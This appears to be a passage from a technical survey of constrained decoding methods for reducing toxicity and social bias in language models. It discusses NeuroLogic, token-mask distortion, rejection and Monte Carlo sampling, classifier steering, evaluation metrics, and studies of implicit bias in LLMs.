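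On CommonGen, quality improved as the lookahead grew to about five to seven tokens and then declined, probably because the guesses got worse. Lookahead also requires extra passes through the model. Because of this added computation, Lu and colleagues tested only the greedy version on GPT-2 without task training. The greedy version raised the human rating from 2.50 to 2.70, above every result for the task-trained model.

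Their English–German test required official European Union terms in 414 sentences. An off-the-shelf translation model used 85.0 percent of the required terms on its own, 97.1 percent with NeuroLogic and 97.2 percent with lookahead. BLEU rose from 32.9 to 33.4 with NeuroLogic and 33.7 with lookahead. So lookahead adds little when a sentence has one or two required terms and the source text already guides the translation.

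### Correcting grid beam search

In *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, Papay and Klinger (2026) examine a weakness of grid beam search that the NeuroLogic paper mentioned only in passing. A partial text that has used a common required word competes for a place in the beam with one that has used a rare required word. The common word usually has a higher probability, so the text containing it stays in the beam and has to fit in the rare word later.

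The proposed correction, fair grid beam search, subtracts the estimated cost of the missing words:

ln P(h) − C(h)

Here h is the partial text, and C(h) is the smallest total of −ln p(v) over any set of tokens v that would complete the requirements, where p(v) is the token's average probability in earlier searches. Suppose the rule requires a common word with an average probability of 0.01 and a rare one with 0.0001. Then −ln p(v) is 4.6 for the common word and 9.2 for the rare one. A text that has used only the common word has a log-probability of −10, and one that has used only the rare word has −13, so grid beam search ranks the first higher. Subtracting C(h) changes the scores to −19.2 and −17.6, which ranks the text with the rare word higher.

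Papay and Klinger tested this with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and 1,000 groups of five random English words. With grid beam search, common words tended to come earlier in the sentence, though the correlation was weak (−0.10). Neither fair grid beam search nor constrained beam search showed a significant tendency. The correction made sentences about 1.4 times as probable on average. Constrained beam search, which keeps a separate beam for each set, produced sentences about 11 times as probable as those from grid beam search, but took 47 seconds per sentence instead of 21.

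With Llama-3.1 8B on CommonGen, the correlation was −0.28 for grid beam search and −0.06 for the fair version. Both methods took more than three minutes to generate one sentence, partly because every word could appear in several forms. That would be too slow for most everyday uses.

The same greediness could affect gender. If a translation must contain a rare feminine noun and a common masculine one, grid beam search may favour texts that put the masculine noun first, which could change who does what in the sentence. Papay and Klinger didn't test translation, and their correction may not suit it, because the average probabilities have to come from similar prompts and every translation has a different source sentence. Fair search also became erratic in preliminary tests when the prompt contained the required words.

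NeuroLogic reduces this competition by grouping texts according to which clauses they have satisfied. However, four clauses can produce 16 groups, and a beam of ten can't hold a text from each. The decoder starts with the highest-scoring groups, so common words may still have an advantage.

### Results on gender in translation

Lu and colleagues used WinoMT for the gender test. For every woman, the rule requires the feminine noun and bans the masculine one, and for every man it does the opposite. As in the lattice experiments, RoBERTa inferred whom the pronoun referred to in one condition, and the researchers supplied the answer in the other. The gap in the table is ΔS, WinoMT's measure of stereotyping.

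| Condition | German accuracy | German gap | French accuracy | French gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without NeuroLogic | 60.5% | 13.3 | 53.0% | 19.3 |
| NeuroLogic, gender inferred | 91.0% | 4.3 | 81.0% | 1.7 |
| NeuroLogic, gender given | 95.0% | 2.4 | 89.9% | 1.5 |

These are large improvements for a method that doesn't change the translation model. On the same benchmark, lattice search with inferred gender reached 81.8 percent in German, though it used a different translation model.

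With inferred gender, 19 percent of the French translations were still wrong, but the gap was only 1.7 because the errors were spread almost evenly between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical roles. The table leaves out ΔG, so it doesn't show whether the translations still got women's gender wrong more often than men's.

A more serious omission is any measure of translation quality, such as a BLEU score or human rating. A sentence that contains "Entwicklerin" but is otherwise nonsense could still count as accurate on gender. The later test with European Union terms suggests that forcing a few German nouns needn't do much harm, but those terms came from an official dictionary, and the model already used most of them. A feminine noun to which the model assigns a low probability could be harder to fit in, especially if it also requires a different article and different adjectives.

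The rule also needs a source for the correct gender. Lu and colleagues report that the RoBERTa model is 78.4 percent accurate. Suppose that figure applies to WinoMT, and that the translation is as accurate as in the last row when RoBERTa is right and as accurate as in the first row when it is wrong. This rough estimate gives 87.5 percent for German and 81.9 percent for French, fairly close to the actual 91.0 and 81.0. Mistakes about the pronoun could therefore explain most of the difference in accuracy between using inferred and given gender.

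If RoBERTa links a pronoun to the wrong person, the search enforces the mistake. For example, if RoBERTa links "she" to the designer instead of the developer, the rule requires "Designerin" and bans "Designer", while the model uses its default masculine form for the developer. If the English sentence has no pronoun, the rule has nothing to enforce.

Some sentences also produce contradictory rules. French uses "journaliste" for both women and men, so the rule as written would require and ban the same word. Including the article ("la journaliste") would usually solve that. A sentence about a female developer and a male developer is harder, because the rule for her bans the noun that the rule for him requires. The predicate only checks whether a word occurs somewhere in the text, so it can't connect the word to either person.

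### Bias without a banned phrase

The stereotype that women are too patient and gentle for surgery contains no word that a sensible rule would ban. A developer could try to ban the combination of "women" and "nursing" with the clause ¬D(women, y) ∨ ¬D(nursing, y). This would block "Women are better suited to nursing", but also "Many women left nursing because of the pay". It would still allow "Ladies make better nurses than surgeons".

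Longer phrases are more precise, but they don't capture how a sentence uses them. Banning "women are worse drivers" would block both the stereotype and the correction "It's a myth that women are worse drivers".

Tone is harder still, because the same words may be friendly to a nervous student and condescending to a professor, as with "You explained that surprisingly well." An implication can also depend on the question. "We only hire talented people" is ordinary advertising when someone asks about a company's standards, but an insult when they ask why it has hired so few women.

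In principle, a formula could list and ban every biased text of a given length, because the number of such texts is finite. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, however, there are about 10⁸⁹ texts of 20 tokens, and someone would first have to decide which of them are biased.

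## What constraints cost in fluency, diversity and computation

NeuroLogic's lookahead kept "Die" in the German example because it estimated what was likely to follow. A plain token mask, which has no lookahead, removes a banned word only when the model is about to write it. By then, the earlier words may have left few good ways to finish the sentence.

Suppose the model has a 0.6 probability of starting a text with word A and a 0.4 probability of starting it with word B. Neither word is on the blocklist, but the second word would be a banned one in 90 percent of the texts that start with A and 10 percent of those that start with B.

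| First word | Probability | Share that obeys the rule | Probability of starting this way and obeying | Share of outputs, token mask | Share of outputs, correct conditioning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 10% | 0.06 | 60% | 14% |
| B | 0.4 | 90% | 0.36 | 40% | 86% |

The mask has nothing to remove at the first step, so 60 percent of outputs still start with A. Conditioning the model on the rule means drawing only from the texts that obey it, in proportion to their original probabilities. Those texts have a total probability of 0.42, and the ones that start with A make up 0.06 of it, so A's share is 0.06/0.42, or 14 percent. The difference between 60 and 14 percent is an example of distributional distortion, the gap between a constrained decoder's output distribution and the model's distribution conditioned on the rule.

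### Deriving the correction

Let y be the text so far and C the event that the finished text obeys the rule. The correct probability of the next token v is then

p(v | y, C) = p(v | y) × p(C | y, v) / p(C | y)

The term p(C | y, v) is the probability that the model would finish without breaking the rule if it added v and then generated the rest without constraints. It is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. A token mask in effect replaces it with 1 for every token that doesn't break the rule immediately. Decoders use this approximation because calculating the exact value would require summing over every possible continuation.

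The shortcut has a predictable effect on whole texts. At each step, the mask divides the remaining probabilities by Z, the total probability of the tokens it left in place. A text that obeys the rule therefore ends up with the probability

q(y) = p(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Correct conditioning divides every such text by the same number, p(C). *AdapTrack* (2025) uses this to compare two texts s and s′ that both obey the rule:

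q(s) / q(s′) = p(s) / p(s′) × (product of the Zs for s′) / (product of the Zs for s)

The product is 0.1 for texts that start with A and 0.9 for texts that start with B, so the mask makes A texts nine times as likely, relative to B texts, as they should be. Texts gain most when the mask removes most of the probability, and these texts are often awkward.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which no word may have more than five letters. The decoder has reached "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". Every token so far was allowed, but "mortg" already has five letters, so the decoder has to leave the word unfinished. A ban on insults can cause a similar problem for a whole sentence. After "You people are nothing but a bunch of", most of the likely endings are insults, and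 removing the listed ones leaves milder insults or nonsense.

Z drops sharply at such dead ends, so it is a useful warning. The probability of the text so far is less useful, as Lipkin and colleagues point out, because it also falls when the probability is spread over many good continuations. For example, no single town is very likely after "She was born in", but Z stays close to 1.

*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop's recommendation system that can name only products on a list. A customer wants soccer shoes, but the list has only used ones. The model gives "used soccer shoes" a probability of 0.324 and "soccer gloves" a probability of 0.06. But it starts with "soccer" 60 percent of the time, and the mask then removes "shoes" because "soccer shoes" is not on the list, so the system recommends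 gloves in 60 percent of cases.

They also prove that the distortion can be large whenever the model puts a lot of probability on forbidden texts. The theorem shows only that a bad case exists for each level of forbidden probability, although they call the effect universal. Since no Z is above 1, masking never makes an acceptable text less probable than it was in the unmodified model, which limits the distortion. If 99 percent of the texts a model would write for a prompt obey the rule, at most 1 percent of the probability can go to the wrong texts. Distortion is therefore a minor problem when the rule bans a rarely used slur, but it could be serious for prompts that invite swearing.

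### Statistical bias and social bias

Papers on this problem usually call the distortion "bias" and a sampler without it "unbiased". An unbiased sampler in this sense reproduces the model's probabilities among the acceptable texts, including the stereotypes in them. In the nurse example, if slurs were equally rare after both pronouns, an unbiased sampler that bans slurs would still make "she" three times as likely as "he".

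Removing the statistical bias can make social bias worse. Suppose that A starts a sentence about immigrants and B one about tourists, and that the model insults immigrants far more often. Correct conditioning removes the insults, but it also cuts the share of sentences about immigrants from 60 to 14 percent, so the model writes far less about the group it treated worst. A token mask keeps the share at 60 percent but forces many of those sentences into unlikely endings. To keep both the group's share and the quality of the sentences, a developer would have to condition separately within each group, which the following repairs are not designed to do.

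### Trying whole texts again

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to condition correctly. The model writes a whole text, and if the text breaks the rule, the program discards it and starts again. This takes 1/p(C) attempts on average, or 2.4 in the example. If only 1 percent of texts obey the rule, it takes 100.

Ye and colleagues' method, DISC (Dynamic Importance Sampling for Constrained Decoding), generates text with a token mask, then accepts each finished text with a probability equal to the product of its Zs. In the example, it accepts 10 percent of A texts and 90 percent of B texts, which restores the correct proportions. If it rejects K texts in a row, it generates K more and picks one with probability proportional to its product of Zs. The share of A falls from 60 percent to 23 percent when K is 2, and to 16 percent when K is 4.

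With no limit on K, DISC needs as many attempts on average as rejection sampling, but it can stop early and still return a text that obeys the rule. Ye and colleagues tested it on retrieval tasks, where the output had to match an entry in a list of millions, but did not measure toxicity or perplexity. One test used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to retrieve the right item from 4.6 million. The relevance score was 0.34 without a constraint, 0.60 with an ordinary mask and 0.74 with DISC and K set to 4. DISC took 77 seconds, compared with 20 for unconstrained decoding and 172 for the ordinary mask. It was faster than the mask because it checks the list on the graphics processor and considers only the 50 most probable tokens.

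*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reduces the waste in rejection sampling by recording failures. While the model writes, the program notes every next token that would have made the rule impossible to satisfy and subtracts their probability from later draws. The samples follow the correct distribution from the first accepted text onwards. When generating test files for database software, the method failed 70 to 95 percent of the time after 100 samples, while a simpler version that recorded only the rejected texts still failed more than 99 percent of the time after 1,000. The savings build up over many samples from one prompt, so a chatbot that answers each message once would gain little.

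### Resampling near the original text

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, did test toxicity. Their method, Gen-C, changes a text that breaks the rule into a similar one that obeys it:

1. The model writes an ordinary text, such as "He's full of" followed by a swear word.
2. For each position, the program calculates how probable every other token would be if the rest of the text stayed the same.
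3. It treats the positions as independent of one another. This makes it easy to condition on the rule exactly and draw an acceptable text, such as "He's full time employed".
4. The positions aren't really independent, so the program weights each candidate to correct for the difference between this approximation and the model. It then draws one candidate according to the weights.

The rule banned a public list of offensive words, with and without a space in front. These words split into 871 potentially bad tokens, many of them harmless on their own, so Gen-C bans complete token sequences instead of individual tokens. It also converts each candidate to its standard tokens before checking it, which stops a banned word from getting through when it is split in an unusual way.

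The test ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The number of continuations per prompt is 25 in the main text but five in the results table and the appendix.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
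| Llama 3 | 38.3% | 7.6% | 0.43 | 14.45 |
| Word ban | 32.4% | 6.9% | 0.40 | 14.50 |
| Gen-C | 28.0% | 6.4% | 0.37 | 14.50 |

Under the same simplifying assumptions as for GPT-2, the share of toxic single continuations fell from 9.2 percent to 7.5 percent with the word ban and to 6.4 percent with Gen-C. The word ban's 18 percent reduction is close to the one-fifth reduction that Gehman and colleagues' filter achieved on GPT-2. Gen-C achieved a 31 percent reduction with the same list, so the extra benefit must come from the other words in the text.

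That fits the theory, because texts that lead up to a swear word often contain other hostile words, and correct conditioning makes these texts rarer. But Ahmed and colleagues also tried several temperatures for the approximation in step 2, and a sharper approximation might favour blander text regardless of the rule. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

The small rise in perplexity is an average over all the prompts, most of which don't invite a banned word. If the ban raised perplexity by 5 points in one text out of a hundred and didn't change the others, the average would rise by 0.05, as in the table. Adding a word filter to weak steering raised perplexity from 5.72 to 14.15 on prompts chosen to provoke Llama-2.

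The main drawback is the computation in step 2. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a 20-token text has about 2.6 million altered versions to score. Ahmed and colleagues didn't have the hardware to score them all, so they kept only the most probable alternatives.

### Steering with a toxicity classifier

A classifier can sometimes detect a condescending sentence, which a word list can't. But most classifiers judge a whole text, so p(C | y, v), the chance that token v leads to an acceptable text, is hard to estimate before the text is finished. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, estimate it by having a smaller model quickly draft a rough continuation for each of the ten most probable next tokens. The classifier scores each draft, and the gradient of the score, which shows how small changes to the text would affect it, gives an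 estimate for similar continuations as well. The decoder then multiplies each token's probability by this estimate.

The SConE method was tested on the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 with 400 prompts, half of them toxic. The model generated ten continuations of up to 25 tokens for each prompt.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
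| Sampling | 37.3% | 0.37 | 12.2 |
| Beam search | 17.3% | 0.18 | 8.0 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.8% | 0.05 | 15.5 |
| SConE | 0.3% | 0.02 | 14.9 |

The classifier that steered SConE and selected the best-of-10 texts also produced these scores, so people might find the texts more toxic than the table suggests. Because this affects both methods, the comparison between them is more reliable than the absolute scores. For a 25-token text, SConE needs at least 250 drafts, with a classifier score and gradient for each. Best-of-10 needs ten complete texts and ten scores, and it already removed most of the measured toxicity. SConE's extra computation is easier to justify when acceptable texts are so rare that ten samples may not include one.

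Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, use the gradient to rewrite a complete reply. ("Bias" has a third meaning here, a number that the program adds to a logit.) The gradient indicates which tokens would improve the classifier's score at each position, and the program draws one guide token b for each. These tokens needn't form a sentence. The model writes the reply again from the start, choosing at each position the token v with the highest value of

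s(v) − w × r × ‖e(v) − e(b)‖²

Here s(v) is the token's logit, e is its embedding, w sets the strength of the steering, and r keeps the penalty on the same scale as the logits. Tokens whose meanings are far from the guide token's get a larger penalty. The program repeats both steps several times and returns the reply that the classifier rates best.

On 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the new method's average maximum toxicity was 0.21, compared with 0.26 or 0.27 for four other steering methods. Perspective API rated 6.8 percent of its text toxic, the same share as for BOLT, the strongest of the four. Its perplexity was 25.6, compared with 27.3 for BOLT. The results table doesn't include the unsteered model, so it doesn't show how much toxicity any of the methods removed. The new method produced 23 tokens per second and BOLT 9.5, mainly because the new method's gradient doesn't have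 to pass back through the whole generation process.

### Keeping several partial texts

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the distortion while the texts are still growing. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied it to language models at a cost similar to that of beam search. The program keeps N partial texts, called particles, and repeats three steps:

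1. It extends each text with a token that the mask allows.
2. It multiplies the text's weight by Z, so a text that has just lost most of its options loses most of its weight.
3. It draws N texts from the current ones in proportion to their weights. Good texts may appear several times, and poor ones tend to disappear.

If the opening example uses ten particles, about six start with A and four with B. After the mask removes the banned second words, each A text has a weight of 0.1 and each B text has a weight of 0.9. The A texts then make up 0.6 of the total weight of 4.2, which is the correct 14 percent.

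The split won't always be six to four, and with few particles the errors don't average out. If the program picks one text by weight, A's share is 60 percent with one particle, 41 percent with two, 26 percent with four and 17 percent with ten. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes this kind of estimate as "consistent (but biased)", meaning it approaches the right answer as the number of particles grows but is slightly off on average for any fixed number.

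*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the correction helps. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got 53.1 percent of database queries right without a constraint. A grammar mask raised this to 55.9 percent, and weighting ten masked queries by their Zs raised it to 59.7 percent. Adding resampling and a check that the columns existed in the right tables raised it to 62.0 percent. Extra checks of this kind rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token. The gain from the weights alone was modest, but Loula and colleagues suggest that distortion may be worse in ordinary language than in code.

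An ordinary mask has to check every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, which is fast with a word list but too slow with a neural classifier. Lipkin and colleagues draw a token from the model, check only that one, and if it fails, exclude it and draw again. They typically needed two or three checks. In a pattern-matching test, this gave the same distribution as the mask and took 0.13 seconds per text instead of 6.91. The rejected tokens and their probabilities also provide an estimate of Z, so the method works inside sequential Monte Carlo. On a task that required valid data files, accuracy was 68 percent without a constraint (2.4 seconds per file), 78 percent with the faster sampler (3.8 seconds) and 90 percent with five particles (10.5 seconds).

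Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, reduce the number of particles needed. They train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model, to imitate the language model. The hidden Markov model is simple enough that a program can use it to calculate how likely a partial text is to satisfy the rule later, and this estimate guides the choice of tokens from the start. The method requires this extra training before it can generate text.

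These last three papers tested their corrections on code, data formats, molecules and sentences with required keywords. It is unknown how much the same corrections would reduce toxicity or stereotyping, though Gen-C's results are encouraging for toxicity. Resampling can also reduce diversity, because after several rounds many particles may be copies of one early text. This is a problem for a developer who wants to offer users several distinct versions.

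### What fluency scores miss

Breaking a stereotype raises perplexity even when the writing is just as good, as in the nurse example. The effect is largest in short texts. Suppose a model gives "his" a probability of 0.9 and "her" 0.1 in a sentence about a surgeon washing before an operation. If the other tokens stay equally probable, changing "his" to "her" raises the perplexity of a ten-token sentence by 25 percent and of a 50-token text by 4 percent. If an earlier sentence established that the surgeon is a woman, "her" is the only correct choice, but "his" still gives lower perplexity if the model's probabilities are unchanged.

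Scoring only the tokens outside the changed word would show more clearly whether the constraint damaged the rest of the text. Human ratings are better still, as long as the raters don't share the stereotype.

Perplexity also depends on how unusual the requirement is. When Ahmed and colleagues used SConE to make the same model more toxic, perplexity rose to 23.9, compared with 14.9 when they made it less toxic. Toxic replies to polite prompts are rare, so even well-written ones would have high perplexity. Conversely, beam search had the lowest perplexity in their toxicity test because it produced repetitive text.

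A very high perplexity is stronger evidence of poor fluency. In Pynadath and Zhang's keyword test, two older methods included the keyword every time, but their texts had perplexities of 475 and 242 and scored 0.25 and 0.21 out of 1 on a grammar classifier. Pynadath and Zhang's method included the keyword in 99 percent of texts, with a perplexity of 23 and a grammar score of 0.73. The older methods did much worse on both measures, so their sentences were probably broken. In the toxicity test, BOLT had a better grammar score but a worse perplexity than Pynadath and Zhang's method, so neither was clearly more fluent.

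BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, so it can score a translation with the wrong gender higher than a paraphrase that avoids gender. If the reference is "The nurse finished her shift", then "The nurse finished his shift" shares four of its five words, while "The nurse came off duty" shares only two.

Repetition scores usually count repeated three-word sequences within a single text, so they miss repetition across replies. A chatbot that answered every sexist joke with "Everyone deserves respect" would get a perfect score on each reply. Detecting this requires comparing replies to different prompts. Comparing several samples for the same prompt shows whether a constraint has reduced the model's range. More variety isn't always an improvement, because a wider range of insults also counts as diversity.

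### What a developer needs access to

Someone who can see only a model's finished text can still use rejection sampling, best-of-N and requests for revision. Rejection sampling is enough to condition exactly on a blocklist, as long as the model's outputs comply often enough. That condition fails for models like NSFW-3B, whose replies were usually still unsafe after three attempts.

Some interfaces accept a logit bias, a number to add to the logits of chosen tokens. Adding −5 makes a token about 150 times less likely relative to the others. The bias normally applies throughout the reply, so it can't vary with context, for example by blocking "on" only after "mor". Interfaces may also return log-probabilities, often only for the few most probable tokens. These are enough to detect when a blocklist is about to remove a lot of probability, because Z is 1 minus the probability of the blocked tokens.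 They aren't enough for methods such as CAFIE that adjust the whole vocabulary. Providers can offer these features for one model but not another, so a developer has to check the exact model before choosing a method.

Structured outputs, which force a reply into a fixed format, are more widely available. A developer could require a data field for a pronoun and allow only "he", "she" and "they". But a format rule does not control the meaning of a free-text field, so stereotypes can appear there as easily as before. Dang and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, production systems including OpenAI's interface enforce formats by masking one token at a time. These systems therefore have the distortion described above, and a reply can reach its length limit before the format is complete.

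Chat models normally sample their replies. Beam search multiplies the computation by the beam width and is better suited to tasks such as translation. NeuroLogic and the lattice method for translation both use beam search, so they are mainly options for developers who run the model themselves.

Hidden reasoning causes further difficulties. Many current chat models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the provider may show only a summary or nothing. A filter on the visible answer can't stop a stereotype in the reasoning from influencing the conclusion. Applying the filter to the reasoning as well could stop the model from working out why a word is offensive. Any probabilities the interface returns for the answer are also harder to interpret. If r is the hidden reasoning, the probability of an answer y is

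p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

The interface can report only p(y | x, r), the probability of answer y given prompt x and the reasoning r that the model happened to write. Comparing one reply about a man with one about a woman therefore mixes the effect of gender with chance differences in the reasoning, so a fair comparison needs many runs of each. Reasoning also makes reranking take more computation. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer, eight candidates take 8,800 tokens.

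### Model calls and access compared

The table counts forward passes of the main model for a text of n tokens. It leaves out the computation used to process the prompt and to run a judge. A judge that writes critiques can use more computation than the generator.

| Approach | Passes of the main model | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocklist | n | Token bans |
| SalienSimTop-k | n, plus retried steps | Probabilities and token embeddings |
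| Rejection sampling | n / p(C) on average | Finished text |
| Best-of-N | Nn | Finished text |
| BiasFilter, eight candidates | About 8n | Text, in segments |
| CAFIE, R altered prompts | (R + 1)n | All next-token probabilities |
| COFT | 2n | All next-token probabilities |
| Two-pass translation, beam of k | About 2nk | All next-token probabilities |
| NeuroLogic without lookahead, beam of k | nk | All next-token probabilities |
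| DISC, limit K | Up to 2Kn | Next-token probabilities |
| Gen-C | n per sample, plus scoring altered texts | All next-token probabilities |
| SConE | n, plus at least 10n drafts by a smaller model | Probabilities and the classifier's gradients |
| Discrete auto-regressive biasing | n for each rewrite | Logits, embeddings and the classifier's gradients |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, N particles | Nn | Next-token probabilities |

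More passes don't always increase the running time proportionally, because the hardware can often run them in parallel, as it did with COFT's two branches. Generating five particles took Lipkin and colleagues between 2.6 and 5 times as long as generating a single text, depending on the task. Rewriting a reply in rounds can't be sped up this way, because each round can start only after the previous one finishes.

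## Which biases and which speakers the constraints miss

More computation doesn't help if the constraint checks for the wrong thing. A constraint passes biased text that lacks the feature it detects and rejects harmless text that contains it. Both errors can hurt the same person. A word list that misses a polite insult to a gay employee may also stop him from saying that he is gay.

### Two letters that pass every word rule

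Suppose a manager uses a language model to write recommendation letters for two analysts with identical records. Each of them built a pricing tool that four departments use. The model writes:

- "Daniel was the most original analyst on my team. Four departments use his pricing tool, and I expect him to lead a group of his own soon."
- "Laura was the most dependable analyst on my team. Colleagues in four departments enjoy working with her, and she will be a great support to any group."

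Both letters are warm, and neither contains a word that a sensible list would ban. A toxicity classifier would probably rate both near zero. The main problem is that Laura's letter omits the pricing tool, and a ban can't act on a missing word. A logical rule could require "pricing tool" in both letters, but only if someone had thought of it in advance. Comparing next-word probabilities with the names swapped would work better here, because "original" is probably more likely after "Daniel". This comparison could still miss a bias made up of small differences across many words.

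A reader with only Laura's letter would have no reason to complain, and a fairness judge that scores one text at a time has the same problem. The pattern appears only across many letters. Say the model mentions the pricing tool in 60 percent of letters for men and 40 percent for women. With n letters per group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4/n + 0.4 × 0.6/n)

That is 22 percentage points with 10 letters per group, which is larger than the gap, and 7 points with 100. An audit would therefore need about 100 letters per group to find a gap that could affect every woman the manager recommends.

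A text filter has even less text to check when the model is asked for a decision. If a manager asks which analyst to shortlist for promotion, the whole answer may be "Daniel".

### Bias in models that reject stereotypes when asked

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 for this less visible kind of bias. GPT-4 did well on direct questions, correctly declining to guess on 98 percent of the BBQ questions that didn't contain enough information to answer. Bai and colleagues then gave all eight models two indirect tests, covering 21 stereotypes with 33,600 prompts. They call what these tests measure implicit bias, by analogy with tests of automatic associations in people, without claiming that models have an unconscious mind.

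In the first test, the model has to write one of two group words, such as "girl" or "boy", after each word on a list. If N(a, A) is the number of words from set A that the model pairs with group a, the score is

bias = N(a, A) / (N(a, A) + N(a, B)) + N(b, B) / (N(b, A) + N(b, B)) − 1

A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype. In one example, GPT-4 paired "girl" with seven subjects, five of which were in the arts and humanities. It paired "boy" with seven others, five of which were sciences. This gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another example, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", which gives a score of 1.

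The second example may partly reflect other meanings of the colour words, since English uses "black" for gloomy moods and bad days. The models showed less bias when names of African origin replaced the colour words. But they showed the expected bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, including several about age, disability and gender that don't have this ambiguity.

The second test measures bias in decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. It also tended to recommend applicants with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status jobs. The bias was weaker when the prompt described one person and required a yes or no answer, a format many fairness tests use.

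A blocklist can't help when a model assigns workshops to Julia and Ben, because both names have to appear in the answer whichever way it assigns them. A judge might not help either, because when Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own answers for bias, it mostly failed to find any. Assigning the workshops at random would be fair, but someone would first have to recognise that the question invites a stereotype.

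Results on the first test also predicted results on the second to some extent. When GPT-4's association score was one point higher, the odds of a decision against the marginalised group were 2.68 times as high. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word pairs may have influenced its decision. Bai and colleagues also designed the decisions to match the associations, which they acknowledge makes the decisions less like real ones.

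Training a model to avoid offensive answers may make this worse. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues found that models trained this way were less likely than models without that training to represent race internally when a prompt was ambiguous. They suggest that the model's safeguards then fail to activate. If so, masking identity words during decoding could have a similar side effect, although they did not test that.

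### What remains in newer models

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on fifteen of the stereotypes, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.589 to 0.181. OpenAI's o3, which reasons, scored 0.130, while GPT-4.1, which doesn't, scored 0.413, but these are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Reasoning barely changed the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.519 to 0.491) or Llama 3.3 (0.462 to 0.461).

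The stereotype about skin tone was the least affected. Apsel and Jones suggest that words such as "dark" and "light" have too many other meanings, which fits the finding about ambiguity in *Aligned but Blind*. Scores fell sharply for two model families, so a developer who can turn on reasoning should try that before building a constraint. But the word test is easy to recognise as a test, and a lower score on it doesn't guarantee fairer decisions.

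*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines everyday decisions by GPT-5.4. For each social group, a model wrote 20 characters with different names, backgrounds and preferences. GPT-5.4 then played each character and chose between two reasonable actions, such as filling in the census online or on paper. Only 25 percent of the very conservative characters chose the online census, compared with all the characters in the other political groups. All the non-binary characters made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one.

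The study found 506 such disparities across 804 combinations of an everyday activity and a social dimension (race, gender identity or politics). This doesn't measure how common bias is, because the researchers kept rewriting scenarios that produced no disparity. But chance can't explain most of the cases, since an unbiased model would have produced only about 150 false alarms with a 5 percent significance threshold and up to four attempts per combination. The groups came out in the same order in 92.8 percent of a set of 306 cases with Gemini 3.8 Flash and in 94.1 percent with Qwen3.8-Max. Those runs reused the same characters, so some of the stereotypes may come from the character descriptions.

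Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for white, Black and Asian characters. A single choice hardly matters, but as Alexander and colleagues point out, an assistant that habitually phones a clinic instead of booking online, or texts a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate, leaves its user with fewer records for a later complaint. Each message would pass any text filter. In the experiment, however, the model was told each character's group, which a real assistant would usually have to infer.

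Developers' own tests detect little of this bias. The bias and integrity section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers political even-handedness, the BBQ bias benchmark and election integrity. Anthropic reported that the previous generation performed similarly to earlier models on bias and refused very few harmless requests. BBQ is useful for catching regressions, but GPT-4 already scored nearly perfectly on BBQ's ambiguous questions while failing the indirect tests.

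*ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a newer version of BBQ, is harder for models because it implies a person's group instead of naming it. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's accuracy on questions that lacked the information needed to answer them fell from 0.97 to 0.76, and Claude-4.5-Haiku and GPT-5-mini lost even more. These models guessed when they should have declined to answer, but their guesses were less stereotyped than those of open models. All eight open models tested were more biased when the group was only implied.

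Open toxicity is now much rarer. Kirsten, Habernal and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Inference Acceleration on Bias of LLMs*, planned to compare toxicity across groups but dropped the idea because three small chat models produced so little of it. A word filter therefore has little to remove from a well-trained chat model's output, and it can't detect most of the bias that remains.

### Harmless text that detoxification suppresses

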